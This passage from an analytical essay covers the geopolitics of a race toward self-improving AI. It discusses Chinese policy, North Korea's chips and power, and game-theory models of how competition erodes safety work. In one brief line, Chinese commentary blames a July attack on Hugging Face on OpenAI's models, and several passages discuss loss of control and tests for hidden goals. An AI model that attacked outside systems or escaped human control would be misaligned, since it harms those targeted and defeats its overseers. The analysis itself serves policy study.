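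Yang also lists China's advantages in AI: plentiful electricity and data, a complete range of industries, and millions of factories in which to try the technology. The main weakness is that China still depends on foreigners for the best training chips. Yang sees a worldwide shift from building ever larger models to applying them, and welcomes it because China is strong at applying them. A Chinese strategist who believes this has little reason to choose a race in which chips matter most.

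Some Chinese scholars also doubt that the American approach is working. In a critique of Trump's new terminology summarised by ChinaTechNews, Jiang Yuhao argues that huge spending on AI has raised productivity mainly among data-centre operators and software developers, while other industries have gained little.

China's leaders have also warned about losing control of AI. CBS News reports that in June 2026 Xi spoke of the danger of a "loss of control", and that a month later he said countries must work together to keep AI under human control. In mid-November *Qiushi* published a stronger warning. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the *Qiushi* article said AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest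 language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

A single article is limited evidence of China's policy. The Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and some readers think the journal was giving its own view, not announcing a change of policy. The article did not call for slowing down, and Xi combined his warnings with support for faster innovation. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, says that refusing to develop AI is certainly not the answer to the danger. Zhong blames the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models on America's market-led approach. A Chinese official might sincerely worry about loss of control and also find the subject useful for criticising the United States.

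Chinese state media have published one argument for going slower. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, that an "arms race" in AI would do incalculable harm. He thought a country might create the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone would require international cooperation. He preferred to slow down slightly and get the safety right. China Daily published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that his views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

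The Chinese government has rejected calls for a slowdown. Leia Wang, a Carnegie scholar, told CBS News that Beijing sees the idea as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. China might be refusing because it is racing to build superintelligence, but a country that wanted only economic growth from AI would refuse too.

### Who is doing the building?

In the United States, private companies build the most advanced models and decide what to research. The government influences them as a customer and regulator, and in September 2026 it obtained a voluntary safety agreement from several of the leading companies. The need for such an agreement suggests that the government does not direct their research.

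The Genesis Mission, which Trump established by executive order in November 2025, is the closest the United States has to an official project to build self-improving AI. In the order, Trump compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He directs the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research in fields such as energy, biotechnology, materials and semiconductors. The semiconductor research could help AI development indirectly, but the mission's purpose is to speed up science in general, and the order does not call for building an AI that designs its own successor.

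China's government does more to provide infrastructure. In October 2026 its leaders called for an integrated national computing network, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. Writing in *Qiushi*, the network scientist Liu Yunjie described computing power as a matter of national security. He cited tests in which computers 2,000 kilometres apart trained a model at 98% of the efficiency of a single site. If that works at scale, China could combine scattered chips and partly make up for having fewer of the best ones. The network would serve factories and hospitals as well as AI laboratories. When Xi visited a computing hub that month, he warned against disorderly expansion, which suggests that he is not trying to win a race at any cost.

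In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that records how AI agents use tools in real tasks and feeds those records back into training. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop". It reported that the system had discovered over 100 new neural network architectures in two days, but that count doesn't show whether any of them would improve a full-size model. Qian thinks that by most technical readings the system is an attempt at recursive self-improvement, although the institute did not use the term.

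The state may fund research that it did not order. Qian finds that scientists in state-backed laboratories "creatively" interpret AI+, the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy, to justify research they already want to do. The institute presented its work partly as a contribution to AI+. Scientists also influence the government. In April 2025 the AI professor Zheng Nanning briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi, and the wording of the 2026 Five-Year Plan closely follows ideas that Chinese scientists had already promoted.

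Either government could be running a secret project. It would need large numbers of chips and many of the people who now work openly for companies and universities, but, as Stokes warns, its facilities would look much like civilian ones. In the public record, both governments support an industry they do not fully direct.

### What Chinese companies say about self-improvement

Chinese companies now talk much more openly about self-improvement. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told a state-backed technology forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. She said her field had begun to see a practical path to it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). jacquesthibs reports that by November Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's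 chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its newly committed code. Anthropic reported a similar share for May, so the two companies may have automated similar parts of their work.

American companies describe self-improvement as a software loop, while many Chinese researchers expect it to involve robots. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has described a loop in which a model perceives its surroundings, predicts what an action will do, carries it out with a physical body and learns from the result. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that AI cannot keep improving on a fixed stock of text, because the text contains only what people have already expressed.

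A robot can practise only as fast as the physical world allows, so this loop would be much slower than one made of software. China may find the idea attractive partly because a slower path would give its chip industry time to catch up. It has plenty of factories and robots but too few advanced chips. Qian suggests that American companies, which have the chips, find a software explosion plausible because it would likewise suit their interests.

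Chinese laboratories have different priorities. Zhipu treats coding agents as central, DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots, and nearly all the leading companies are putting more effort into AI that writes code. A company can take the first steps of the American approach to self-improving AI by automating its programming to save money, even if it doesn't believe in an intelligence explosion.

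### Is the race an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the race to superintelligence is largely a story told by Americans. *When the chips are down* (April 2026), which he wrote with three co-authors, traces who promoted that story. One of the co-authors sets out the main findings in Transformer.

Technology companies began citing the threat of China to argue against regulation soon after 2017. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors cited the same threat to argue for military spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022, and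 Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

The idea of a race to AGI in particular spread through a smaller group. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended tighter export controls and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. Some of the people who later worked on Biden's chip controls came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank. The foundation Open Philanthropy, whose concerns include catastrophic risks from AI, funded CSET, RAND, and fellowships that placed AI specialists in government. In 2024 Dario Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner brought the case for beating China to a wider public in essays. Soon afterwards Aschenbrenner started an investment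 fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. That makes its criticism of the foundation's influence more credible, since Transformer had a financial reason to omit it.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* tells a similar history and adds that Bostrom had not discussed decisive strategic advantage as a matter of great-power rivalry. Researchers first wanted to restrict computing power so that nobody could misuse advanced AI, and Washington later applied the idea mainly to China. The essay also notes that Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", though he later became a prominent advocate of winning it. Alvin Graylin, a technology entrepreneur, calls the race "a false narrative" in CFR's *The Myth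 of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

Profiting from a belief does not make it wrong. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere, and they can change their minds in public. In January 2025 Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI.

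Who promoted the idea therefore matters less than whether China was racing, and on that question even the advocates' own writing supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar effort to beat China. But he also wrote of what would happen "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", so by his own account China was not yet racing.

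The usual reply is that China has now started racing. Wu told Alibaba's annual conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. In January 2026, leading researchers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at AGI-Next, a summit held by Zhipu and Tsinghua University, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). These events and the companies' plans for self-improvement make it hard to argue that only Americans take the goal seriously.

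The reply is stronger against a claim about Chinese companies than against one about the Chinese state. Companies have commercial reasons to sound ambitious, and Zhang Peng gave his account of AGI shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public. Alibaba may also be unusual, since jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AGI but not superintelligence. None of the companies' statements shows that Beijing has told them to reach superintelligence before the Americans. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument fits 2022 best, when Washington based its policy on a Chinese race to AGI for which there was little evidence. It fits late 2026 less well, partly because companies in both countries now have similar ambitions.

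### How a mistaken belief can start a race

In a security dilemma, a false belief that a rival is racing can make itself true. Suppose two states would both prefer that neither of them raced to superintelligence, but each would hate to be the only one holding back. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a state, with higher numbers being better:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
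|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 4 | 0 |
| The state races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival is racing with probability p, holding back is worth 4 × (1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 3 × (1 − p) + 2p, which simplifies to 3 − p. Holding back is better only if p is below one third.

Suppose the true probability that the rival will race is 10%. The state should hold back, which is worth 3.6, compared with 2.9 for racing. But if lobbyists or poor intelligence lead it to believe the probability is 40%, racing looks better, at 2.6 compared with 2.4. The state starts a project. Its rival sees this, concludes that the probability of a race is now close to 100%, and starts its own, which makes the first warning appear correct. Each state ends up with an outcome worth 2, when both could have had 4.

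Correcting a state's false belief that its rival is racing can stop the race only if both states prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Alex Capri, a trade and technology expert quoted by CBS News, calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each state would race even if it knew the other was holding back, so correcting the belief would change nothing. But Capri also says that each country accelerates to avoid becoming the other's victim. If fear is the main motive, better information about the rival could stop the race, but it could not if each government wants dominance for its own sake.

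American officials restricted chip exports to China partly because they feared a Chinese lead in AGI. The controls gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips, and The Cairo Review describes Huawei's attempt to rebuild the whole semiconductor supply chain in China. Yang argues that outside pressure often encourages innovation. China may want these chips for factories and phones, but they would also make it a more capable competitor if it later decided to race.

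Proposals to slow down can feed the same suspicion. In September 2026 Amodei called for democracies to keep the largest possible lead in AI over autocracies so that they could slow down safely. China's foreign ministry responded that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI. Matthews (2026), in *China is threatening America in the AI race*, takes Chinese competition seriously but warns the United States not to encourage Beijing to believe the two countries are in an existential struggle.

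American analysts could also make the opposite mistake if they search Chinese documents for "AGI" and "recursive self-improvement" and find little, because Chinese laboratories can automate their research without using either term. Qian recommends tracking the laboratories' capabilities instead. But capabilities are also a poor guide to intentions, because a company that automates its coding may only want cheaper software.

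## Could North Korea or another weaker state join the race?

North Korea could not build self-improving AI with the chips and electricity it has now, and there is no public evidence that it is trying to. It uses AI, mostly foreign, to steal money, get its workers hired abroad and improve its weapons. A country in this position has almost no chance of overtaking the United States and China. But it could still build a system capable enough to be dangerous, or lose control of one, and it could try to copy, steal or borrow what it cannot make.

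### What North Korea does with AI

North Korean scientists have worked on AI since the 1990s. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, a survey by 38 North, a Stimson Center project that monitors the country, mentions a 1998 program called Eunbyul that plays the board game Go, and later systems that forecast air pollution and drought. In April 2019 the government added "informatization", which means digitising the whole economy, to the economic aims in Article 26 of its constitution. This is a much more modest aim than AGI.

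38 North also found a 2022 military study in which two researchers trained a simulated combatant using reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The reward depended on whether the combatant won, what share of its shells hit the enemy, and how much of the battle it survived. These criteria suggest that the simulated battle was a small artillery engagement. 38 North calls North Korea's simulations embryonic.

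AI now helps the regime earn money. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes IT workers who use AI to get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and hackers who use it to write malicious code. The income pays for weapons, and for ports and other construction at home.

Kim Jong Un also wants AI in his weapons. He called for more AI and automation while touring munitions factories in September 2026 (Reddy, 2026, *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*). Outsiders cannot easily check what his weapons can do. After a drone test in 2025, the RAND analyst Bruce Bennett told The Korea Daily that it was unclear how much of the flying AI had done and how much people had done (*Not just nukes*).

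In November 2026 North Korea presented its first official chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom. It answers questions about science and technology and warns users not to ask about politics. A banner at the launch described the model as "our style", which usually means home-made. New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* suggests the developers more likely started from an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

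Neither of the 38 North surveys describes a North Korean project to build self-improving AI. Kim Sang-bae, a professor at Seoul National University, writes in *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* that the country cannot develop cutting-edge models. State newspapers present AI mainly as a way to strengthen the nation and the state's authority, according to NK Insider's *North Korea isn’t building the next ChatGPT. It’s building something else*. A secret project is possible, and 38 North cites reports that North Korea's military intelligence agency is setting up AI research units near the top universities. But a few research units could not do much without far more computing power.

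### Too few chips and too little power

Khang Vu, a visiting scholar at Boston College, thinks North Korea has enough skilled people for large-scale AI, but too few advanced chips, too little electricity and poor data (*North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI*, The Diplomat, 2026).

Chips are North Korea's tightest limit. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* repeats a South Korean state think tank's list of the hardware North Korea uses for AI: Nvidia's Tesla P100 (a data-centre chip from 2016), its GeForce RTX 2070 (a gaming card from 2018) and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820 (a phone processor about as old as the P100). Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that newer ones have surpassed, does the arithmetic of AI training roughly fifty times as fast as a P100. Old chips are good enough to analyse reconnaissance images or guide a drone. North Korea cannot make better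 ones, since South Korean authorities know of only three semiconductor plants there, according to The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025).

Money is less of an obstacle than one might expect. North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and the FBI blames them for taking more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance in a single theft in October 2026 (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). President Trump said afterwards that "we don't know if it's North Korea" (Prothom Alo, *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance*). If an advanced chip costs $30,000, $6 billion would buy 200,000 of them. Laundering would use up some of the money and smugglers would charge a large premium, but even 50,000 chips would transform the country's AI research.

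North Korea's difficulty is getting someone to deliver the hardware. A source in China told Daily NK, a news service that covers North Korea, that trading companies had brought in graphics cards and high-performance computers for state organisations. The claim comes from one unnamed source, and such shipments would be far too small for a modern training cluster.

North Korea might be able to power a second-rate cluster if it could get the chips. Vu concludes that it could not power the data centres, as it generated only 4.2% as much electricity as South Korea in 2024, but this conclusion may be slightly too strong. South Korea generates about 600 terawatt-hours a year, so North Korea generates about 25, or 2.9 gigawatts on average. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. At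 full power it would use a third of North Korea's electricity. A site one-tenth as large would use about 3%, which a dictatorship could probably spare, and would have room for tens of thousands of modern chips.

The data problem Vu describes is mainly military. North Korea's best source of battlefield data is Russia's war in Ukraine, a long land war that differs greatly from a sudden war around Seoul. An AI that does AI research would need other data, such as code and scientific papers, much of which is public. North Korea would still lack the leading companies' private records of failed experiments.

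### Why the regime might still want it

Survival is the most obvious motive. Even with nuclear weapons, North Korea's regime might fear that American or South Korean AI could find its missiles or help kill its leaders. Vu thinks recent American operations in Venezuela and Iran make an attack on the leadership highly likely if war breaks out in Korea.

North Korea could try to deter attacks on its leaders with an AI much simpler than a superintelligence. It could let the AI launch nuclear weapons if the AI lost contact with the leadership, which would make killing the leaders less useful to an enemy. Vu warns that the AI might mistake a broken communications link for such an attack. A weak state could therefore lose control of an AI, with terrible results, long before it could build one that improves itself.

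The regime also distrusts stronger countries, including its friends, and its official philosophy, *juche*, prizes self-reliance. It can easily lose access to foreign AI services. Jung (2025) notes in *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* that OpenAI banned user accounts from North Korea in early 2025. A government that expects both enemies and patrons to cut off its access has a reason to want an AI that no one else can shut down.

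38 North observes that North Korea prefers tools whose effects are large relative to their cost. Hacking fits this preference because it is cheap from the first day. Self-improving AI would do the work of thousands of scientists whom the country cannot afford, but only after it had run huge numbers of expensive experiments.

The same survey finds that North Korea often chooses the easiest option, such as making small changes to open-source software, instead of developing its own technology. This suggests it would wait for others to build advanced AI and then copy them. Its leaders might also fear the technology. The regime forbids its citizens to discuss politics with a chatbot, so it would have good reason to worry about an AI that could outwit its security services.

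### What the nuclear programme shows

North Korea has already built nuclear weapons, a technology that much richer countries tried to deny it. It tested its first device in 2006 and has gone on to develop nuclear missiles under heavy sanctions. *Shopping for Mass Destruction*, a paper by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that North Korea's procurement networks got foreign technology from willing exporters and naive businesses. This shows that the regime will fund a weapon for decades and that determined smugglers can get round export controls. But RUSI also finds that the weapons programmes still depend on foreign technology and will for a long time.

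The comparison with AI fails mainly because a bomb is useful even if the enemy has better ones. An old design can destroy a city, and a few dozen bombs may deter an invasion by an enemy with thousands. North Korea tested its first device 61 years after the United States did and still gained most of the protection it wanted. It would gain much less from an AI that matched what the leading states had years earlier. If the leader worked at five times the normal pace, as in the earlier example, a follower two years behind would trail by ten years of ordinary progress.

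Nuclear weapons and AI also require different materials. North Korea has its own uranium and can enrich it, so it needed only a limited quantity of smuggled parts to start production. Advanced chips come from a supply chain that even China has not reproduced. A cluster needs tens of thousands of them, and they become outdated within a few years, so North Korea would have to keep smuggling in more.

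In one way, though, AI is much easier to get than a nuclear bomb, because anyone with an internet connection can download the weights of a good AI model.

### Ways around the shortage of compute

North Korea would have the most control over a model it trained itself, because its engineers would choose the data and the directive. They can probably train small models this way now. Self-improvement would require much more compute, since experiments can use far more than final training runs. A state that stockpiled enough chips for one large training run would still lack the compute for most of the research needed to design the next model.

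An open-weight model is one that somebody else has already trained and that anyone can download for free. Developers can then use transfer learning, which means training it a little further on a small set of new data. 38 North notes that this takes much less computing power than starting from scratch, and that a researcher at Kim Il Sung University published a paper on the technique in 2023. Developers could, for instance, take a model that foreign scholars built to recognise objects from the air and train it to recognise military vehicles.

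The best open models are good but not the best available. Claude Opus 5.5 led a capability index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with a score of 58 in late September 2026. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it presented as the leading open-weight model. The gap in points cannot be converted precisely into months, but a state that relied on open models would always be behind the companies that release them. Transfer learning also produces a specialised version of an existing model, not a generally more capable successor.

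A state that stole a leading company's weights could get a better model than any it could download. 38 North reports that some North Korean workers have permission to steal intellectual property from their employers, but it describes no case in which they obtained a leading model's weights. The state would have the company's best model as of the day of the theft, but it would need chips to run it. If the model had a trillion parameters and each took one byte of memory, one copy would fill about 63 of North Korea's P100 chips, which hold 16 gigabytes each. An automated laboratory would need many copies, and more chips for their experiments. The state would also lack the staff who knew the model's faults, so it would be more likely to misjudge whether the AI was safe to use.

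North Koreans working inside foreign companies could supply some of that knowledge. 38 North describes a North Korean who interviewed with an AI-focused organisation and drew interest the same day from about 20 other companies with AI development jobs. Such workers bring home wages, experience and sometimes stolen technology. But many are less expert than their job titles suggest. According to The Korea Daily, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some operators who could not write basic code on their own had used its models to get and keep jobs. Even a real expert would usually see only part of a company's work, and North Korea would still lack the company's data centres.

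A weaker state could use an ally's data centres for compute. Russia and North Korea signed a treaty in June 2024 that covers cooperation on AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. In October 2026, their education chiefs agreed to more exchanges on AI, Sokolin (2026) reports in *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*. But a former South Korean diplomat quoted by The Moscow Times says Russia cannot produce high-performance chips for itself, let alone for an ally.

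China has far more to lend, and according to Kim Sang-bae its cooperation with North Korea mainly involves AI research. But China is also short of the best chips and has little reason to give them to a neighbour it cannot fully control. If it did help, it could watch the work, copy the results or cut off the power, so North Korea would lose the independence that made the project attractive.

North Korea might rent computing power from a commercial cloud service under a false name. 38 North warns that cloud services could undermine sanctions, which mainly restrict physical goods, and recommends that providers screen their customers better. A small rental might escape notice, but renting tens of thousands of chips for months would attract attention.

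The most plausible way for North Korea to attempt self-improving AI would be to run an open or stolen model on Chinese chips. It would need luck to get the weights and would need China's consent to use the chips, and it would probably still be years behind. It needs neither to use AI in cyberattacks. According to Kim Sang-bae, Microsoft reported in October 2026 that two North Korean groups had used an open-source AI security framework in their attacks.

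### What would change the assessment

The clearest warning would be a large delivery of modern chips, or a new data centre with its own power supply. A Chinese decision to give North Korea long-term use of a major cluster would matter even more, and would be harder to see from a satellite. An open-weight model that could do most AI research unaided would also matter more, because North Korea could use it in place of a competent research staff and would then need only the hardware.

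Better algorithms could also reduce the number of chips needed. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years (100,000 ÷ 3⁵). This estimate is optimistic for a small cluster, since some improvements work only on large models. But it suggests that North Korea could eventually build something like today's best AI, even if it never caught up with the leaders.

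Better algorithms would help the leading states as well as North Korea, so they would not necessarily bring it closer to dominating its rivals. But the risk that an AI might escape control or help to make a terrible weapon depends on the capability of the AI itself, and every year more states would be able to reach a given level. If the United States and China agreed to stop, they would therefore soon have to deal with the weaker states too.

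### How middle powers differ

Middle powers such as South Korea, Britain and France have more of the resources that North Korea lacks. South Korea generates about 24 times as much electricity as the North, can buy advanced chips legally, and has companies that make the memory that AI chips need. Its researchers can work openly with foreign colleagues. It could build a serious national AI project within a few years, though it could not easily match what the largest American companies spend.

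Most of the best AI chips that middle powers use are American designs, so Washington can limit how many they buy. But these countries also have some bargaining power. The clearest case is the Netherlands, where one company makes the world's most advanced chip-printing machines. A middle power can use such an advantage to gain access to American AI, or a say in how the leading states use AI, while spending much less than it would on a race it would probably lose.

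Many of them have more reason than North Korea to fear falling behind, because they have no nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, North Korea could remain fairly secure with poor AI while a richer country without the bomb became vulnerable. South Korea relies on American protection, which works only if the United States still has the power and will to defend its allies after AI has changed the balance of power. A government that doubted this might want its own AI, its own bomb or both. Russia is closer to North Korea's position, since it has a large nuclear arsenal but few advanced chips.

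For now, South Korea is mostly trying to use AI in its armed forces. President Lee Jae Myung has written that 50 soldiers with AI robots, drones and precise missiles could handle thousands of enemies. The country's military takes an average of 14.1 years to put a new system into service, according to a South Korean institute cited by the Institute for the Study of War, so it may struggle to use even the AI it already has. Succeeding could also provoke North Korea, which Kim Sang-bae warns might attack first if it came to believe that the South's AI threatened its nuclear arsenal.

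## When does competition push a state to take more risk?

A state can build self-improving AI faster by doing less safety work. Testing a new model for hidden goals takes weeks, chips and skilled staff that could go into building its successor. A state can wait for the results if it has no rival, but a rival close behind may win the race in the meantime.

Researchers study this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In most of their models, states take more risk when the race is close, when the winner gains much more than the loser, and when cutting safety reliably gives a state a lead. The models differ on whether a worse catastrophe would make any state more careful, mostly because they differ on whether one state's caution does any good while its rival rushes ahead.

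### Speed against safety

The builders of the first atomic bomb faced a similar choice. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and privately urged the US government to delay so that the team could do more calculations. The team showed ignition was very unlikely, but some members worried until after the first test. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes the American hurry partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

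The "alignment tax" is the time and computing power that safety work uses. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that American and Chinese developers are already minimising it, citing OpenAI's decision to disband its main long-term safety team in May 2024. The disbanding is weak evidence, since a company can move such work elsewhere. Some safety work also speeds up development, because an AI that its developers cannot trust is less useful for research. The models below mostly leave out this benefit and assume that safety work only slows development.

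### Racing to the precipice

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster for everyone.

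Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6, so it scores 0.3. A team with a capability of only 0.7 can beat it by cutting safety to 0.3, which gives a score of 0.4. The weaker team then builds the AI, with a 70% chance of disaster.

A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The remaining variables are the number of teams, n, and what they know about one another's capabilities.

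Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
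| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Less enmity between teams makes it safer, and so does a higher μ, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting. Surprisingly, knowledge can make the race more dangerous. In the first row, the risk rises from zero to 42% as the teams learn more about themselves and each other.

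Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the laggard can catch up by cutting its own to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard will therefore let the leader win only if s is no higher than Δ/e. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.3 has to keep its safety level down to 0.3 to stay ahead, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that did not know how close its rival was might have chosen a higher safety level.

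When information is private, each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams then assume they are probably ahead and take more precautions. Weak teams take more risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. This protection can fail. In the last row of the table, where enmity is lower and capability matters little, open information is safer.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team at full enmity has no more reason to avoid a disaster that kills everyone than to avoid coming second, since both are worth 0 to it. The model leaves out the main reason to think rivals might restrain themselves, which is that disaster might be much worse than losing.

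### What luck changes

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable than that, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck decide part of the outcome. They study two states, and if k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

(Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity.) The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A state that leads by 0.3 wins 57% of the time if m is 1, 86% of the time if m is 6, and almost always if m is 20. A lead tends to be less decisive when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive when the new technology is an improved version of an old one.

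A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because giving up the same amount of safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. The early history of the atomic bomb roughly fits this. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take. It spent heavily, kept the results secret, and later went ahead with the first test despite Teller's fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

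Decisiveness also determines whether knowing a rival's capability is dangerous. Two states may cut safety to get ahead if they learn that they are close, but compete less if they learn that they are far apart. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and his co-authors, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous only if decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Armstrong's warning about information therefore applies best to a predictable race between bitter enemies.

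Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with examples from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States could not check, believed it was far behind, and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, by contrast, publicly demonstrated that the two countries were close, and it prompted the Americans to rush their own satellite program. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. A few selected cases cannot test the model, however, and most of these show how hard states competed rather than how much safety they gave up.

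It is unclear how decisive a race to self-improving AI would be. Companies have made much of their progress by scaling up designs they already understood, which suggests a high m, but the last steps might need a new idea. A state's willingness to take risks also depends on what it learns about its rival. A government may cut its tests short if it learns that its rival is two months behind, but may feel able to finish them if it learns that its rival has stopped training.

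These models also leave it uncertain how a laggard would behave. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use the technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap between bitter enemies makes the race more dangerous. A very hostile laggard may take the risk because it has little to lose.

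### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who think a race is inevitable often call it a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if neither had. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race this way. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a number for the strength of the rivalry. Safety work slows capability growth, so whichever state does more of it loses security, and both do as little as possible. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so the danger of one does not restrain the players.

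*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race that again includes the risk of catastrophe. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from the extra danger. If they move at the same pace, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the slower one comes first with probability x, which is less than a half.

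Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. One country's payoffs are then:

| | When c = 1 | When c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

When c is 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, a country does better by matching its rival, which RAND calls a coordination game. Both countries do best if they stay at the baseline pace, so they have a reason to cooperate, but each would accelerate if it expected the other to. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game when c rises above (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. In this example, that gain is 2.

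Abraham and colleagues also rule out the game of chicken, in which each side wants to do the opposite of the other. It would arise in their model only under strange conditions, such as if a slower country were more likely to win.

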